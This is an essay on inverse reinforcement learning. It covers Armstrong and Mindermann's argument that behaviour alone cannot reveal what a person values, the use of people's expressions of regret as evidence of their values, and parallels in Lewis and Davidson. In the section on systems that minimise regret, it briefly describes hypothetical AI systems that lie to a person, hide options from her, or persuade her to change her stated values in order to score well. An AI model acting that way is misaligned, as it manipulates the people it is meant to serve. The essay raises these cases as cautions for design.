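# Using people's own accounts of their rationality and values to infer what they want

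## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a goal, expressed as numbers, and searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL starts with observed behaviour, such as someone driving in traffic, and searches for a goal that would explain it. This is useful partly because goals are hard to write down by hand. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe a program meant to win a boat race that instead circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. A program that inferred the goal from how people race might avoid this, and could in principle race better than they do.

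People forget things, misjudge odds and give in to temptation, often in systematic ways. An observer who wants to know what a person values has to decide which actions express a value and which are mistakes, and behaviour alone does not settle this. The person's own account might help, since people hold opinions about their own rationality, feel regret and tell stories about why they did what they did. It is an open question whether these accounts can provide the information that observation lacks.

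*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the clearest argument that observing a person's behaviour is not enough to infer what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts, what she values and how she goes about getting it, and asked whether her behaviour determines either.

### Planners, rewards and compatible pairs

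Picture a diner at a buffet with two dishes left, cake and salad. She takes the cake.

Her *policy*, π, is what she would do in every situation she could face, including situations that never arise. For now, her world has only one situation, and her policy is "take the cake". A *reward function*, R, assigns each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much she values it. A *planner*, p, maps a reward function to a policy. It includes everything about how well or badly she pursues what she values, such as her foresight, haste, false beliefs and weakness for sugar. A planner and a reward function form a *compatible pair* when they produce exactly her policy, so that p(R) = π.

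At least two sensible pairs of planner and reward are compatible with her choosing cake over salad. In the first, she likes cake, so cake has reward 1, salad has reward 0, and her planner picks the option with the higher reward. In the second, she wants to eat well but cake tempts her. Salad has reward 1 and cake has reward 0, but her planner adds 1.5 to anything sweet within reach before comparing, so cake wins by 1.5 to 1. A helper laying out tomorrow's buffet should put out cake in the first case and salad in the second.

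Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer knows the policy completely, so that any remaining difficulty cannot come from a shortage of data.

Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p turns R into π. To prove this, let p ignore its input and always return π, so that p(R) = π for any R. Suppose someone insists that the diner's only desire is for the restaurant to burn down. The planner "take the cake, whatever you want" makes that claim fit her behaviour perfectly. The second half of the theorem is that behaviour barely restricts the planner either, because any planner that produces π from at least one reward function is consistent with the behaviour. Both halves hold without further conditions, and the paper calls the proof trivial.

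Observing more behaviour does not resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the diner also orders lunch a day ahead and always orders salad. Weak will at the buffet could explain her choices, but a fully rational person who values cake when it is in front of her and salad when it is a day away would behave in the same way. Observing her in new situations makes the policy longer, but the longer policy is still compatible with every reward function.

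To work out how well a reward function explains the behaviour, an observer has to average over planners: P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p). This requires P(p), the probability of each planner before any behaviour is observed. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is.

IRL researchers already knew of a milder ambiguity, which arises even when the person makes no mistakes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that an expert's behaviour determines the reward function only up to a change called shaping. Shaping assigns an arbitrary number to each situation, then adjusts the reward at each step by subtracting the current situation's number and adding the discounted number of the next. These adjustments cancel along every course of action, apart from a fixed amount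 at the start, so the best policy stays the same even though the reward function can look quite different. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares IRL with economists' equivalent models, reports a proof that observing the agent in two environments with sufficiently different rules determines the rewards up to a constant. This method works when the observer already knows the agent's planner, but the diner's planner is unknown.

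### What a wrong guess can cost

An observer might not mind having several explanations of a person's behaviour if acting on any of them did little harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm as *regret*, the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the one followed. This is unrelated to the emotion of regret, which matters later in the report.

Everitt and colleagues had proved a bound on regret for a related problem, in which a machine receives a reward signal that may be corrupted by errors. For example, a house robot's reward sensor might short-circuit in the shower and give the maximum reading. If no form of corruption can be ruled out, then whatever the machine does, there is a true reward function for which its regret is at least half the maximum that any policy could incur. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to their setting, where the planner corresponds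 to the corruption because it comes between what a person values and what an observer sees.

The proof compares two reward functions: R, which has the widest gap between the best achievable total, M, and the worst, m; and −R, which reverses the sign of every reward. If a helper's policy earns a total of V under R, its regret is M − V. Under −R, the best total is −m and the same policy earns −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest possible regret, so at least one of them must be at least half that amount. By Theorem 1, the observer cannot rule out either R or −R.

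Suppose the diner at the buffet values cake at 1 and salad at −1, or the reverse. A helper who serves cake has regret 0 if she prefers cake and regret 2 if she prefers salad. A helper who tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, which is half the maximum. No policy can guarantee a lower expected regret.

The same vocabulary covers manipulation. Suppose the helper can show the diner an advertisement that makes her take cake. Her policy includes how she responds to advertisements, so in one compatible pair she is rational and values cake after seeing the advertisement. In another, she values salad throughout, and the advertisement puts her in a situation where her policy serves her badly. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of *overriding* a person's reward function, which is putting the person in a situation where their policy has high regret. Whether the helper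 informed or manipulated her therefore depends on the choice of pair, which her behaviour does not settle. They concede that the definition has no natural zero point, since a helper who fails to make an irrational person rational also counts as overriding her.

A referee for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), which published *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, saw little new in the paper's regret bound and advised giving it less weight. That seems right, because the bound matters only while every reward function remains a candidate, and nobody seriously thinks the diner wants the restaurant to burn down. Scientists normally discard silly hypotheses that fit the data by preferring simple ones, and the original part of the paper is its argument that preferring simplicity does not work here.

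### Degenerate and sign-reversed pairs

Some compatible pairs are *degenerate*: they fit the behaviour trivially, for instance by declaring every action ideal. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three.

The indifferent pair joins a reward function that is zero everywhere to a planner that returns π whatever the input. On this account, the diner wants nothing and takes cake by rote. The greedy pair gives reward 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account, the diner wants cake simply because she takes it. For a single choice, this is the same as saying that she likes cake. Over a whole life the two claims differ, because the greedy pair also implies that she wants every wrong turning she takes and every password she mistypes. The anti-greedy pair gives reward −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything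 else, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The flip works on any pair of planner and reward, including sensible ones. The negative of a planner p, written −p, reverses the sign of every reward and then proceeds as p would. If the reward is −R, the two reversals cancel, so −p with −R produces the same policy as p with R. For the tempted diner, salad now has reward −1 and cake has 0. The reversed planner turns these back into 1 and 0, adds 1.5 to the cake because it is sweet and within reach, and chooses the cake.

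| Pair | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | How the planner works | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cake | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Cake |
| Wants salad, gives in to cake | 0 | 1 | Adds 1.5 to sweets in reach, then takes the higher | Salad |
| The tempted diner, signs reversed | 0 | −1 | Reverses signs, adds 1.5 to sweets in reach, then takes the higher | Cake |
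| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the reward | Either |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher immediate reward | Cake |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower immediate reward | Salad |

All six predict the same behaviour, and the advice in the last column covers every possibility.

### Why a preference for short descriptions does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A simplicity prior based on this measure gives a hypothesis less weight the longer its shortest program is. In the usual form, each extra bit halves the weight.

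No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because a program that outputs the pair needs only a short extra instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, to output the policy. The degenerate pairs need only short additions to a program for the policy. The indifferent pair needs a wrapper that ignores its input, and a reward of zero. The greedy pair needs a reward function that returns 1 if the action is the one π picks and 0 otherwise, and a planner that takes the action with the highest reward. Two minus signs turn that into the anti-greedy pair. The degenerate pairs are therefore only slightly more complex than the policy, which makes them close to the simplest compatible pairs.

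The length of these steps depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if converting any pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its own sign reversal, never adds more than c bits to the shortest description. They prove that in such a language, the three degenerate pairs are at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair (Proposition 7), and any compatible pair differs in complexity from its sign reversal by at most c bits (Proposition 8).

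These proofs assume that complexity is measured in a reasonable language, and that assumption can fail. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible account of the diner and every other pair takes a million characters. Measures of complexity in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann appeal to ordinary languages, in which finding the largest number in a list takes a short loop. The appeal is fair, because designing the rigged language would require knowing beforehand which account is the sensible one.

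The size of c is a more serious worry. The same NeurIPS referee, who had read an earlier draft, complained that the corresponding constant could be large and was given no upper limit. The number of pairs that qualify as "among the simplest" can grow exponentially with the constant, so the label means little when c is large. Even when c is small, a simplicity prior can still favour one pair over another. If the prior halves with every extra bit of complexity, a pair that is ten bits simpler gets about a thousand times the prior probability.

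### Whether the sensible pair is more complex

The degenerate pairs are roughly as simple as any pair can be, but to conclude that a simplicity prior leads away from the truth, one also needs the claim that the pair people would call reasonable is clearly more complex. By "reasonable" Armstrong and Mindermann mean compatible with human judgements about rationality. They state this claim as Conjecture 9 but do not prove it, and they describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

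One argument concerns how much a reasonable pair has to specify. It implies a figure for how far the person falls short in every situation. For the diner it must fix how strong the pull of sugar is, whether it is stronger for chocolate than for fruit tart, and which of her other thousand habits are not mistakes at all. The same goes for every known bias, such as anchoring, the pull of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay. Degenerate pairs carry no such table. Regret is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and a constant 1 per step for the anti-greedy pair. (A footnote in the paper prints −1, which the paper's own definition rules out.)

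Another argument is that judgements of rationality vary in ways the policy does not determine. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Joan Miller's 1984 finding that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours differently, and a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answer to a classic gambling puzzle was rational. Some participants in that study changed their minds after hearing an argument. Any definition of a reasonable pairing of rationality and values would therefore have to specify whose judgement it follows, and at what time. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and have not found one.

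This argument has a gap. The sensible pair is complicated, but so is a human being's policy, and what matters is whether the pair is longer than the policy. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by first building her actual values and way of pursuing them. In that case the sensible pair would be as short as the policy, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, and Propositions 7 and 8 would still be true.

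The best answer relies on the table of errors. A program that outputs the sensible pair determines both the policy and how far it falls short in every situation. That program can be about as short as one for the policy alone only if a short procedure can derive the errors from the policy. Nobody has found such a procedure, though a short one should be easier to find than a long one. The referee who had called the assumption unjustified accepted the authors' explanation and raised the paper's score. The argument is decent evidence for Conjecture 9, but far from a proof.

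Much of the practical conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false. Suppose the sensible pair is the simplest of all. Its sign reversal needs two extra minus signs, perhaps four bits, so simplicity favours the sensible pair by odds of 16 to 1. A helper who relies on simplicity alone is then making the diner's lunch, or something more important, depend on how a programming language writes negation.

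### Other measures of simplicity, and other objections

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. A measure that penalises running time might rule out the greedy pair, because its planner checks every action to find the best one, and each check runs the whole policy again. Armstrong and Mindermann reply in an appendix that the indifferent pair avoids this penalty, since its planner never uses the reward function and runs exactly as long as the policy does. For the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, they also assume that a planner may read the reward function's source code. The planner can then recognise code of the form "1 if this is what π does", run π once, and return the result. They only sketch the proof, but the problem remains even if only the indifferent pair avoids the penalty.

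A different proposal requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, since each has one trivial half. Armstrong and Mindermann regard such rules as unprincipled attempts to get around the result, and they show how to evade this one. Any simple rule can be used to split the diner's situations into two groups. For example, she might want nothing at the buffet and take cake by rote, but want exactly what she orders when she orders ahead. The complexity is then divided between the planner and the reward function in whatever proportion is required, and the account is as uninformative as before. The requirement also fails to exclude the sign reversal of a sensible pair, because if the sensible pair is balanced, so is its reversal.

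Machine learning practitioners rarely compute Kolmogorov complexity. They use regularisation, which penalises complicated models more crudely. According to an editor's note to Armstrong's informal version of the argument, the proof does not clearly extend to regularisation but is suggestive there.

In the discussion under that version, one reader argued that a few common-sense tests should eliminate most of the dangerous candidates. If a man picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich with it, for example, that rules out every reward function on which he wanted to stab himself. Armstrong answered that a bit of information can remove any particular bad pair, but that a vast number of bad pairs are simpler than the sensible one. By the time someone has excluded them all, they have written out the sensible pair by hand. Another suggestion was to require that people be fairly good at getting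 what they want. The reply was that if human actions were, for reasons nobody yet understands, making a dystopia more likely than random actions would, a machine with that rule would conclude that people want the dystopia. Both sides agreed that observation does not provide the necessary constraints, but neither gave a worked-out set, so how many it would take remains open.

One possible objection is that the same construction works in physics, where simplicity is nevertheless a good guide. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, but one could put the entire history into the starting conditions and leave the laws empty, with little added complexity. The difference is in how the split is used. Any split that gives the right history is enough to predict what will happen, just as any compatible pair predicts the diner's behaviour equally well. But a helper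 takes the reward function out of the pair and pursues it by means the diner would never have used, so the choice of pair affects what the helper does. The analogy keeps some force, because physicists also ask what would have happened under other starting conditions, and they need the right split to answer that.

A more radical objection is that the simplest predictor of a person may contain no planner and no reward function. It might be a simulation of her brain, or a statistical model in which nothing corresponds to "what she values". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 critique of preference-based approaches, makes a related objection. It argues that people have limited powers of thought, hold values that can't be compared on a common scale, and construct many preferences on the spot, so a reward function may be the wrong kind of object to look for. These are good reasons to doubt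 that planners and rewards describe human psychology, but they don't make it possible to infer what someone wants from behaviour alone. If the shortest predictor has no reward function, a search that must return a pair can attach an empty reward function to that predictor, which gives the indifferent pair again. And someone who wants to help the diner still has to decide which of her tendencies to serve and which to correct, even without describing her in terms of planners and rewards.

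### Normative assumptions

A *normative assumption* favours one compatible pair over another and cannot be derived from observation. Two examples are "eating cake that is in front of you after ordering salad yesterday is a lapse" and "people always choose what they value most".

Every working IRL method makes some assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want. The most common is noisy rationality, which assumes that the probability of a person picking an action rises exponentially with the action's value. It treats errors as random, so it infers that a diner who gives in to cake every night loves cake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, published in 2026, instead requires a stated upper limit on each person's regret, meaning how far they fall short of the best. A limit of 0.5 for the diner rules out the possibility that she wants salad, because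 her regret would then be 1, while a limit of 1 allows it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume that the person improves with practice, and they prove guarantees for some methods and impossibility results in other cases.

A model can also learn the link between values and behaviour from examples. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a model on behaviour paired with known rewards, and it comes close to the best possible score on an existing benchmark of imperfect behaviour. The model needs no theory of human error, but the people it is later used on must err in the same way as those in the training data. Someone must also know the rewards in the training data. This is easy when a robot arm is reaching for a block, but hard when the reward is a diner's considered view of cake, because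 that view is what the model is meant to infer.

Schwarzer and colleagues cite a result that, in some settings, even an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of behaviour can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards.

Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time. A friend who has heard about the diner's diet and sees her reach for the cake knows, or thinks she knows, what is going on, and another friend would probably agree. Theorem 1 applies to these friends as much as to any machine, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. This inference depends on how far people agree, whereas the paper's support for Conjecture 9 relies on their disagreement. The two are consistent if people agree on a great deal and still differ in marginal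 cases, but that has to be settled by experiment. To explain why the judgement feels so easy, the paper compares it to social skill, which most people exercise without effort but nobody has managed to write down as an algorithm.

If the assumptions are in people's heads, an obvious way to learn them is to ask, but the same difficulty arises because a policy covers what people say as well as what they do. When the diner says "I wish I'd had the salad", that is one more piece of behaviour. It also fits the indifferent pair, in which she wants nothing, takes cake, and makes that sound afterwards. Treating her sentence as a true report about her reward function is itself a normative assumption.

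## Treating expressions of regret as true

When the diner says she wishes she'd had the salad, she is expressing *felt regret*, the emotion of wishing one had chosen or fared otherwise. This differs from the technical regret of the previous section, which is used for learning in some computer experiments described later. Most people who heard the diner would believe her. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong asks what an observer would gain by turning that habit into a formal rule that "feelings and expressions of regret encode true reward information". He starts with regret because people seem to use it to work out their own values. For example, someone who regrets missing a train concludes that he wanted to catch it.

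### The sword and the iPhone

A woman is about to receive either a sword or an iPhone as a present, with equal probability, and she can't influence which. Afterwards she will say either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". The observer knows her whole policy. She will say "happy" if she gets the sword and "unhappy" if she gets the iPhone.

Her reward function has four weights, any of which can be negative:

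- α is how much more she values getting the sword than getting the iPhone.
- β is how much more she values saying "happy" than saying "unhappy", whatever she got.
- γ is the extra value of saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" when she has the sword.
- δ is the extra value of saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" when she has the iPhone.

At this stage the two sentences have no meaning. The word "happy" is a noise she may like or dislike making, as she might like or dislike whistling.

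She gains β + γ by saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" if she gets the sword, and β + δ if she gets the iPhone. Armstrong considers only two planners, a rational one that always takes the better option and an anti-rational one that always takes the worse. The rational planner produces her policy if β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0, and the anti-rational planner produces it if both inequalities are reversed. The weight α appears in neither condition, because she doesn't choose the gift. So if we treat her words only as behaviour, we can't infer from them whether she wants the sword.

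A rational woman with weights α = 2, β = 0, γ = 1 and δ = −1 wants the sword and likes to say how she feels. Saying "happy" is worth 1 more to her than saying "unhappy" after the sword, and 1 less after the iPhone. If α is −2 instead, she wants the iPhone but says exactly the same things, so she is still rational but likes to mislead people about which present she prefers.

If the observer assumes that her expressions of regret are true, α has to be positive, which excludes the woman who misleads people. But the assumption doesn't restrict γ, δ or the planner. If the two speech weights are swapped, so that γ = −1 and δ = 1, she would get more reward by lying both times, saying "unhappy" after the sword and "happy" after the iPhone. The anti-rational planner picks the worse option both times, so she tells the truth. Armstrong points out that the assumption doesn't rule out this woman, who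 wants the sword and tries to lie about it but fails.

Trusting the woman does exclude the complete sign reversal that caused trouble in the previous section. Reversing all of the honest woman's weights gives α = −2, γ = −1 and δ = 1, and the negative α breaks the rule. The failed liar reverses only the speech weights and keeps the gift weight. Excluding the complete reversal may be enough for someone buying a present, since the honest woman and the failed liar both want the sword and need different help only with the thank-you card.

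The three degenerate pairs also fail. In the indifferent pair, she wants nothing, so α would be 0. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs attach rewards only to what she does, not to what she receives, so α is again 0. A patched version of the indifferent pair still fits if α is 2, the other weights are 0, and an added planner produces her words by rote. This is an implausible account of a person, but it gives the right advice about the present.

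### Adding an attempt to get the sword

Suppose she can pull one of two levers before the draw. The first raises the chance of a sword to 90 percent, and the second lowers it to 10 percent. With α = 2, the first lever is worth 1.6 more than the second.

This counts only the gift itself. The gift also affects what she will say later and what she will gain by saying it, so a woman who expected to lie badly might reject the sword to avoid embarrassment. Leaving out these effects keeps the decision about the gift separate from the decision about what to say.

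She could be rational or anti-rational when she acts, and either one when she speaks, which makes four possible planners. The table uses α = 2 throughout, on the assumption that she means what she says.

| How she acts | How she speaks | If she pulls the lever for the sword | If she pulls the lever against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationally | Rationally | Possible: she wants to tell the truth and does | Ruled out |
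| Rationally | Anti-rationally | Possible: she wants to lie and fails | Ruled out |
| Anti-rationally | Rationally | Ruled out | Possible: she wants to tell the truth and does |
| Anti-rationally | Anti-rationally | Ruled out | Possible: she wants to lie and fails |

Without the assumption about regret, all eight combinations would be possible, because α could be negative wherever the account needed it to be.

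Simplicity now helps the observer infer what she wants. Suppose she pulls the lever for the sword. Before trusting her words, the observer had to choose between a rational woman who wants the sword and an anti-rational woman who wants to avoid it. By Proposition 8 of Armstrong and Mindermann, these accounts are about equally complex, since one is the sign reversal of the other. Once α is positive, the only anti-rational alternative is a woman who reverses her choices about speaking but not about acting, and a program needs extra instructions to distinguish speaking from acting. If those instructions take ten bits, the usual simplicity prior favours the honest woman by about 1,000 to 1.

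Armstrong suggests repeating variants of the experiment. Suppose the woman faces twenty different choices and always acts in line with what she says afterwards, then faces a twenty-first in which she acts but says nothing. A planner that was rational twenty times and anti-rational the next would need a special clause, so the observer can reasonably infer what she wants from her action alone. Repetition is less useful for ruling out the failed liar, because the instruction "reverse her choices about speaking" covers twenty conversations as easily as one. The odds against her being a failed liar therefore stay at about 1,000 to 1 however long the experiment runs.

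The last column of the table is less reassuring. If she pulls the lever against the sword and then says she is happy to have it, the simplest remaining planner is anti-rational about everything. She wants the sword but acts to avoid getting it, and she wants to lie about it but tells the truth. Armstrong also says that an observer could conclude that such a person is anti-rational. Most of her friends would probably guess instead that she was nervous about swords until she held one, or that she was being polite. The example doesn't allow for a change of mind, and the assumption about regret rules out politeness.

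### When people don't mean what they say

Armstrong says the assumption is "kinda" correct. He wants to know whether the person is speaking privately, to a beloved but formal relative who has just given them the present, or perhaps about a different gift.

In the example with the relative, α = 2, γ = 1 and δ = −1 as before, but β is 3 because the woman likes to sound grateful. β + γ is then 4 and β + δ is 2, so a rational woman says "happy" whatever she unwraps. An observer who hears her praise the iPhone and believes her will buy the wrong present next year. An observer who knows she would say "happy" in both cases won't be misled, but learns nothing about which gift she prefers.

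A reader of the essay imagined the opposite problem, a "hyperregret disorder" in which a person regrets every choice. With β = −3, the woman says "unhappy" whether she gets the sword or the iPhone. Taken literally, her answers mean that she always wants the gift she did not get, and no value of α fits both answers. If she rated her unhappiness on a scale, an observer could compare her ratings for the two gifts and ignore her tendency to regret everything, but only if she used the scale the same way for both.

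Trusting regret only in the right circumstances would repair the strict rule, but would make simplicity much less useful for choosing between explanations. Under the strict rule, any clash between words and actions had to be a mistake in acting. Once some remarks can be insincere, the woman who pulls the lever against the sword and then praises the sword may have acted badly or spoken politely. Each explanation requires one exception, so simplicity is no longer a reason to prefer either. An observer would need a detailed account of when people mean what they say, covering odd influences such as the order of questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig as evidence that this order changes how people assess their own values.

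Armstrong suggests building such an account either by asking people which expressions of regret are genuine or by looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. The first approach means trusting people's meta-statements, which the next section covers. The second would separate what people feel from what they say, which his rule treats as the same. The two differ when, for example, someone thanks a grandmother for a jumper they dislike. Relying on the feeling has its own problems, since people also mispredict what they will regret.

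Whether someone regrets what happened or what she did also matters. In the original example the woman has no choice, so "unhappy" can only be about her luck. Armstrong's follow-up essay, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), gives examples of regret about one's own conduct, such as "Why didn't I stop to think?", and observes that this kind of regret helps people to see themselves as partly irrational. It is therefore evidence about the planner as well as the reward. If the woman pulled the wrong lever and says that she knew better at the time, an observer who believes her learns that she wanted the sword and that her planner failed to get it for her. Regret about luck doesn't show that the planner failed. For example, someone who turns down a bet at terrible odds may well wish she had taken it after the coin lands her way, even though she was right to refuse.

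### Systems that minimise regret

An observer can use regret to find out what a person wants and then try to provide it. A system that aims directly to reduce expressions of regret has easier options. It could tell the woman that swords rust, make sure she never finds out that there was a sword, or make all her choices for her so that she has nothing to blame herself for. Armstrong warns that designers need other normative assumptions to balance this one, or they will "simply create a regret-minimiser".

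A system built only to learn from regret can drift the same way if it can influence what people say. Armstrong and Mindermann give the general calculation in an appendix, which can be adapted to the sword example. Suppose the system assigns 99 percent probability to the woman wanting swords whatever she is told, and 1 percent to her values changing to match whatever she is persuaded to say. Swords are scarce, so she can expect a total reward of 2 if the system leaves her alone. Pebbles are plentiful, so if she came to love them she could collect a reward of 1,000 over her lifetime. Assuming she gets nothing if her values don't change, persuading her to say she loves pebbles has an expected value of 10, five times that of leaving her alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous prize outweighs everything else.

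Designers could tell the system to count only what she said before it had any influence on her. That would block the pebbles, but it is another normative assumption, because it ranks her earlier opinions above her later ones. People do change their minds for good reasons, sometimes after talking to someone who knows more about the subject.

### An extra update or a different prior

An observer can use a normative assumption in two ways. In the example, the woman may want the sword or the iPhone, and she may be rational or anti-rational, with speech weights to match. If the observer starts by giving each of these four accounts a probability of 25 percent, hearing her speak leaves them all at 25 percent, because all four predict the same words.

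The observer can add the assumption as an extra update after she speaks. Suppose the observer thinks expressions of regret are usually but not always true, and multiplies the probability of each account on which her words are true by nine. After rescaling, the two accounts on which she wants the sword have 45 percent each and the two on which she wants the iPhone have 5 percent each. The observer could instead start with these probabilities. The ordinary update then changes nothing, so the final probabilities are the same.

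Armstrong calls the two forms equivalent and notes that either may be easier to compute. A prior has to score every possible pair in advance, including what each imaginary woman would say about every imaginary gift, whereas an update needs only the remarks a woman actually makes. An assumption such as "hardly anyone values pain for its own sake" is easier to write as a prior, since it doesn't depend on any remark.

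The equivalence holds when the observer knows the whole policy, as Armstrong assumes. It can fail if the observer applies the rule to a single remark. Suppose the observer takes "happy" to mean that the woman is glad she didn't get the other gift. The polite woman says "happy" whatever she gets, so the observer would conclude that she prefers the sword if she got the sword, and the iPhone if she got the iPhone. No single prior gives both results, because her policy is the same in both cases.

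### Definition or evidence

In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong argues that because observation can't establish normative assumptions, they must be part of the definition of a person's reward function. On this view, a procedure that combines the woman's behaviour with the chosen assumptions defines what she wants, and there is no further fact about what she wants that could make her remark true or false. The only question about the regret assumption is whether people judge it to be a good definition.

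A reader objected that this seems to assume moral anti-realism, and that a realist could explain the rest of the essay equally well. In the sword example, a realist would say that there is a fact about what the woman wants, and that her remark is fallible evidence of it, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature.

Armstrong's inference does look too quick. A question can have an answer even if the evidence doesn't settle it, and behaviour is not the only possible evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves describe a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she has the better hand. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and judge from his confident play that his hand is better. For this one hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice ran on a computer program, one version would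 estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. Someone who read the program could tell which Alice it was, provided its labels meant what they seemed to mean.

In practice, though, the realist is not much better off. An observer who treats the woman's remarks as evidence of what she wants needs some idea of how often such remarks are wrong. If they are true four times in five, one remark raises the observer's confidence from 50 percent to 80, and a second, independent remark that agrees raises it to 94. But checking the figure of four in five would require comparing people's remarks with what they really wanted, which behaviour alone can't reveal. So the realist also has to assume, without support from observation, how reliable the remarks are.

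Both sides would presumably change the rule when it gives a silly answer about polite thanks, but they disagree about what should happen once nobody can think of further changes. A machine that treats regret as evidence still assigns some probability to the possibility that the woman wants something else, so it has a reason to keep asking her, whereas one that treats the finished rule as a definition has no such reason once it has worked out what the rule implies. This seems a good argument for building machines on the evidential view, even for designers who think Armstrong is right about the philosophy.

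### Lewis and Davidson on interpreting a stranger

Philosophers of language had studied a similar problem decades earlier. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the particles in his brain and how he would react in other circumstances. The task is to infer Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words from these facts. Lewis asks how the physical facts determine the mental ones, to whatever extent they do, rather than how someone would work them out in practice.

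Lewis proposes six principles, all drawn from common sense about people, and at least three apply to the sword example. The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. The Principle of Charity requires those beliefs and desires to be roughly what the interpreter's would have been in Karl's place, allowing for differences in upbringing, such as whether he learned to like raw eel. The Principle of Truthfulness requires Karl to share in a convention of speaking the truth, which includes wanting not to shout "lion" unless there is one. The failed liar fits these principles poorly, because her desires give her no reason to say what she says and she has no wish to be truthful. An interpreter who followed Lewis would therefore prefer the honest woman to the failed liar, without having to count the bits in a program.

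Lewis also offers a position between Armstrong's and the realist's. He holds that, by definition, a system of beliefs and desires counts as Karl's only if it more or less fits the principles. The claim that nearly every human being has such a system is empirical, though so well confirmed that people take it for granted. This position suits regret better than either simpler view. Some general connection between what people want and what they say may be part of what wanting means, but any particular statement, such as "I'm happy with my gift", can still be false.

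In his 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis applied the test to the kind of creature rather than the individual. He compares Karl to a defective pocket calculator. One of its internal states may count as storing a certain number because the same state does so in other calculators of that model, even if the faulty one doesn't respond normally. Likewise, a woman who regrets everything may still want the sword, if she is in the state that amounts to wanting a sword in people generally. This test also allows for a failed liar, but Lewis insists that such failures can't be common, so nobody could interpret the whole human race as failed liars.

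Donald Davidson, whose work Lewis drew on, describes an interpreter who must work out both what a speaker's sentences mean and what the speaker believes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, which sentences the speaker holds true depends on both, much as behaviour depends on both a planner and a reward function. The interpreter separates the two by assuming that the speaker is logical and believes roughly what the interpreter would believe in the same position. For Davidson, interpretation requires the assumption that the speaker reasons logically, because without enough consistency there would be no thoughts or language to interpret. He does not regard it as a guess about the speaker's abilities or a kindness.

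If that is right, a thoroughly anti-rational person is impossible, which rules out one of Armstrong's two planners. But the argument concerns speakers as a whole. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *conceptual schemes* describes Davidson as committed to the view that a person's beliefs about the world can't all be false, so a single remark about a present could still be false. Charity is also easiest to apply to things that both people can see. When a stranger talks about a rabbit and points at it, the interpreter can look at the rabbit. When the woman says that she is happy, the interpreter can see the sword but can't see whether she is happy.

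Davidson accepts that several interpretations may fit a speaker equally well, and compares choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison fails for a sign reversal. Which day is warmer doesn't depend on the temperature scale, but which present to give a woman does depend on whether we interpret her as wanting the sword or the iPhone. Lewis refused to accept such a tie. If someone proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect but different solutions, he wrote, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints".

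Lewis's Manifestation Principle says that an interpreter should be able to infer a person's beliefs from what that person is disposed to say, unless the person has some special reason for deception or secrecy. Lewis thought there should be a similar principle for desires but wasn't sure how to state it. Armstrong's proposal to trust expressions of regret looks like an attempt at one. Polite thanks illustrate why such a principle is hard to state. To recognize that a woman thanking her grandmother has a reason to flatter her, the interpreter must already know something about what the woman wants.

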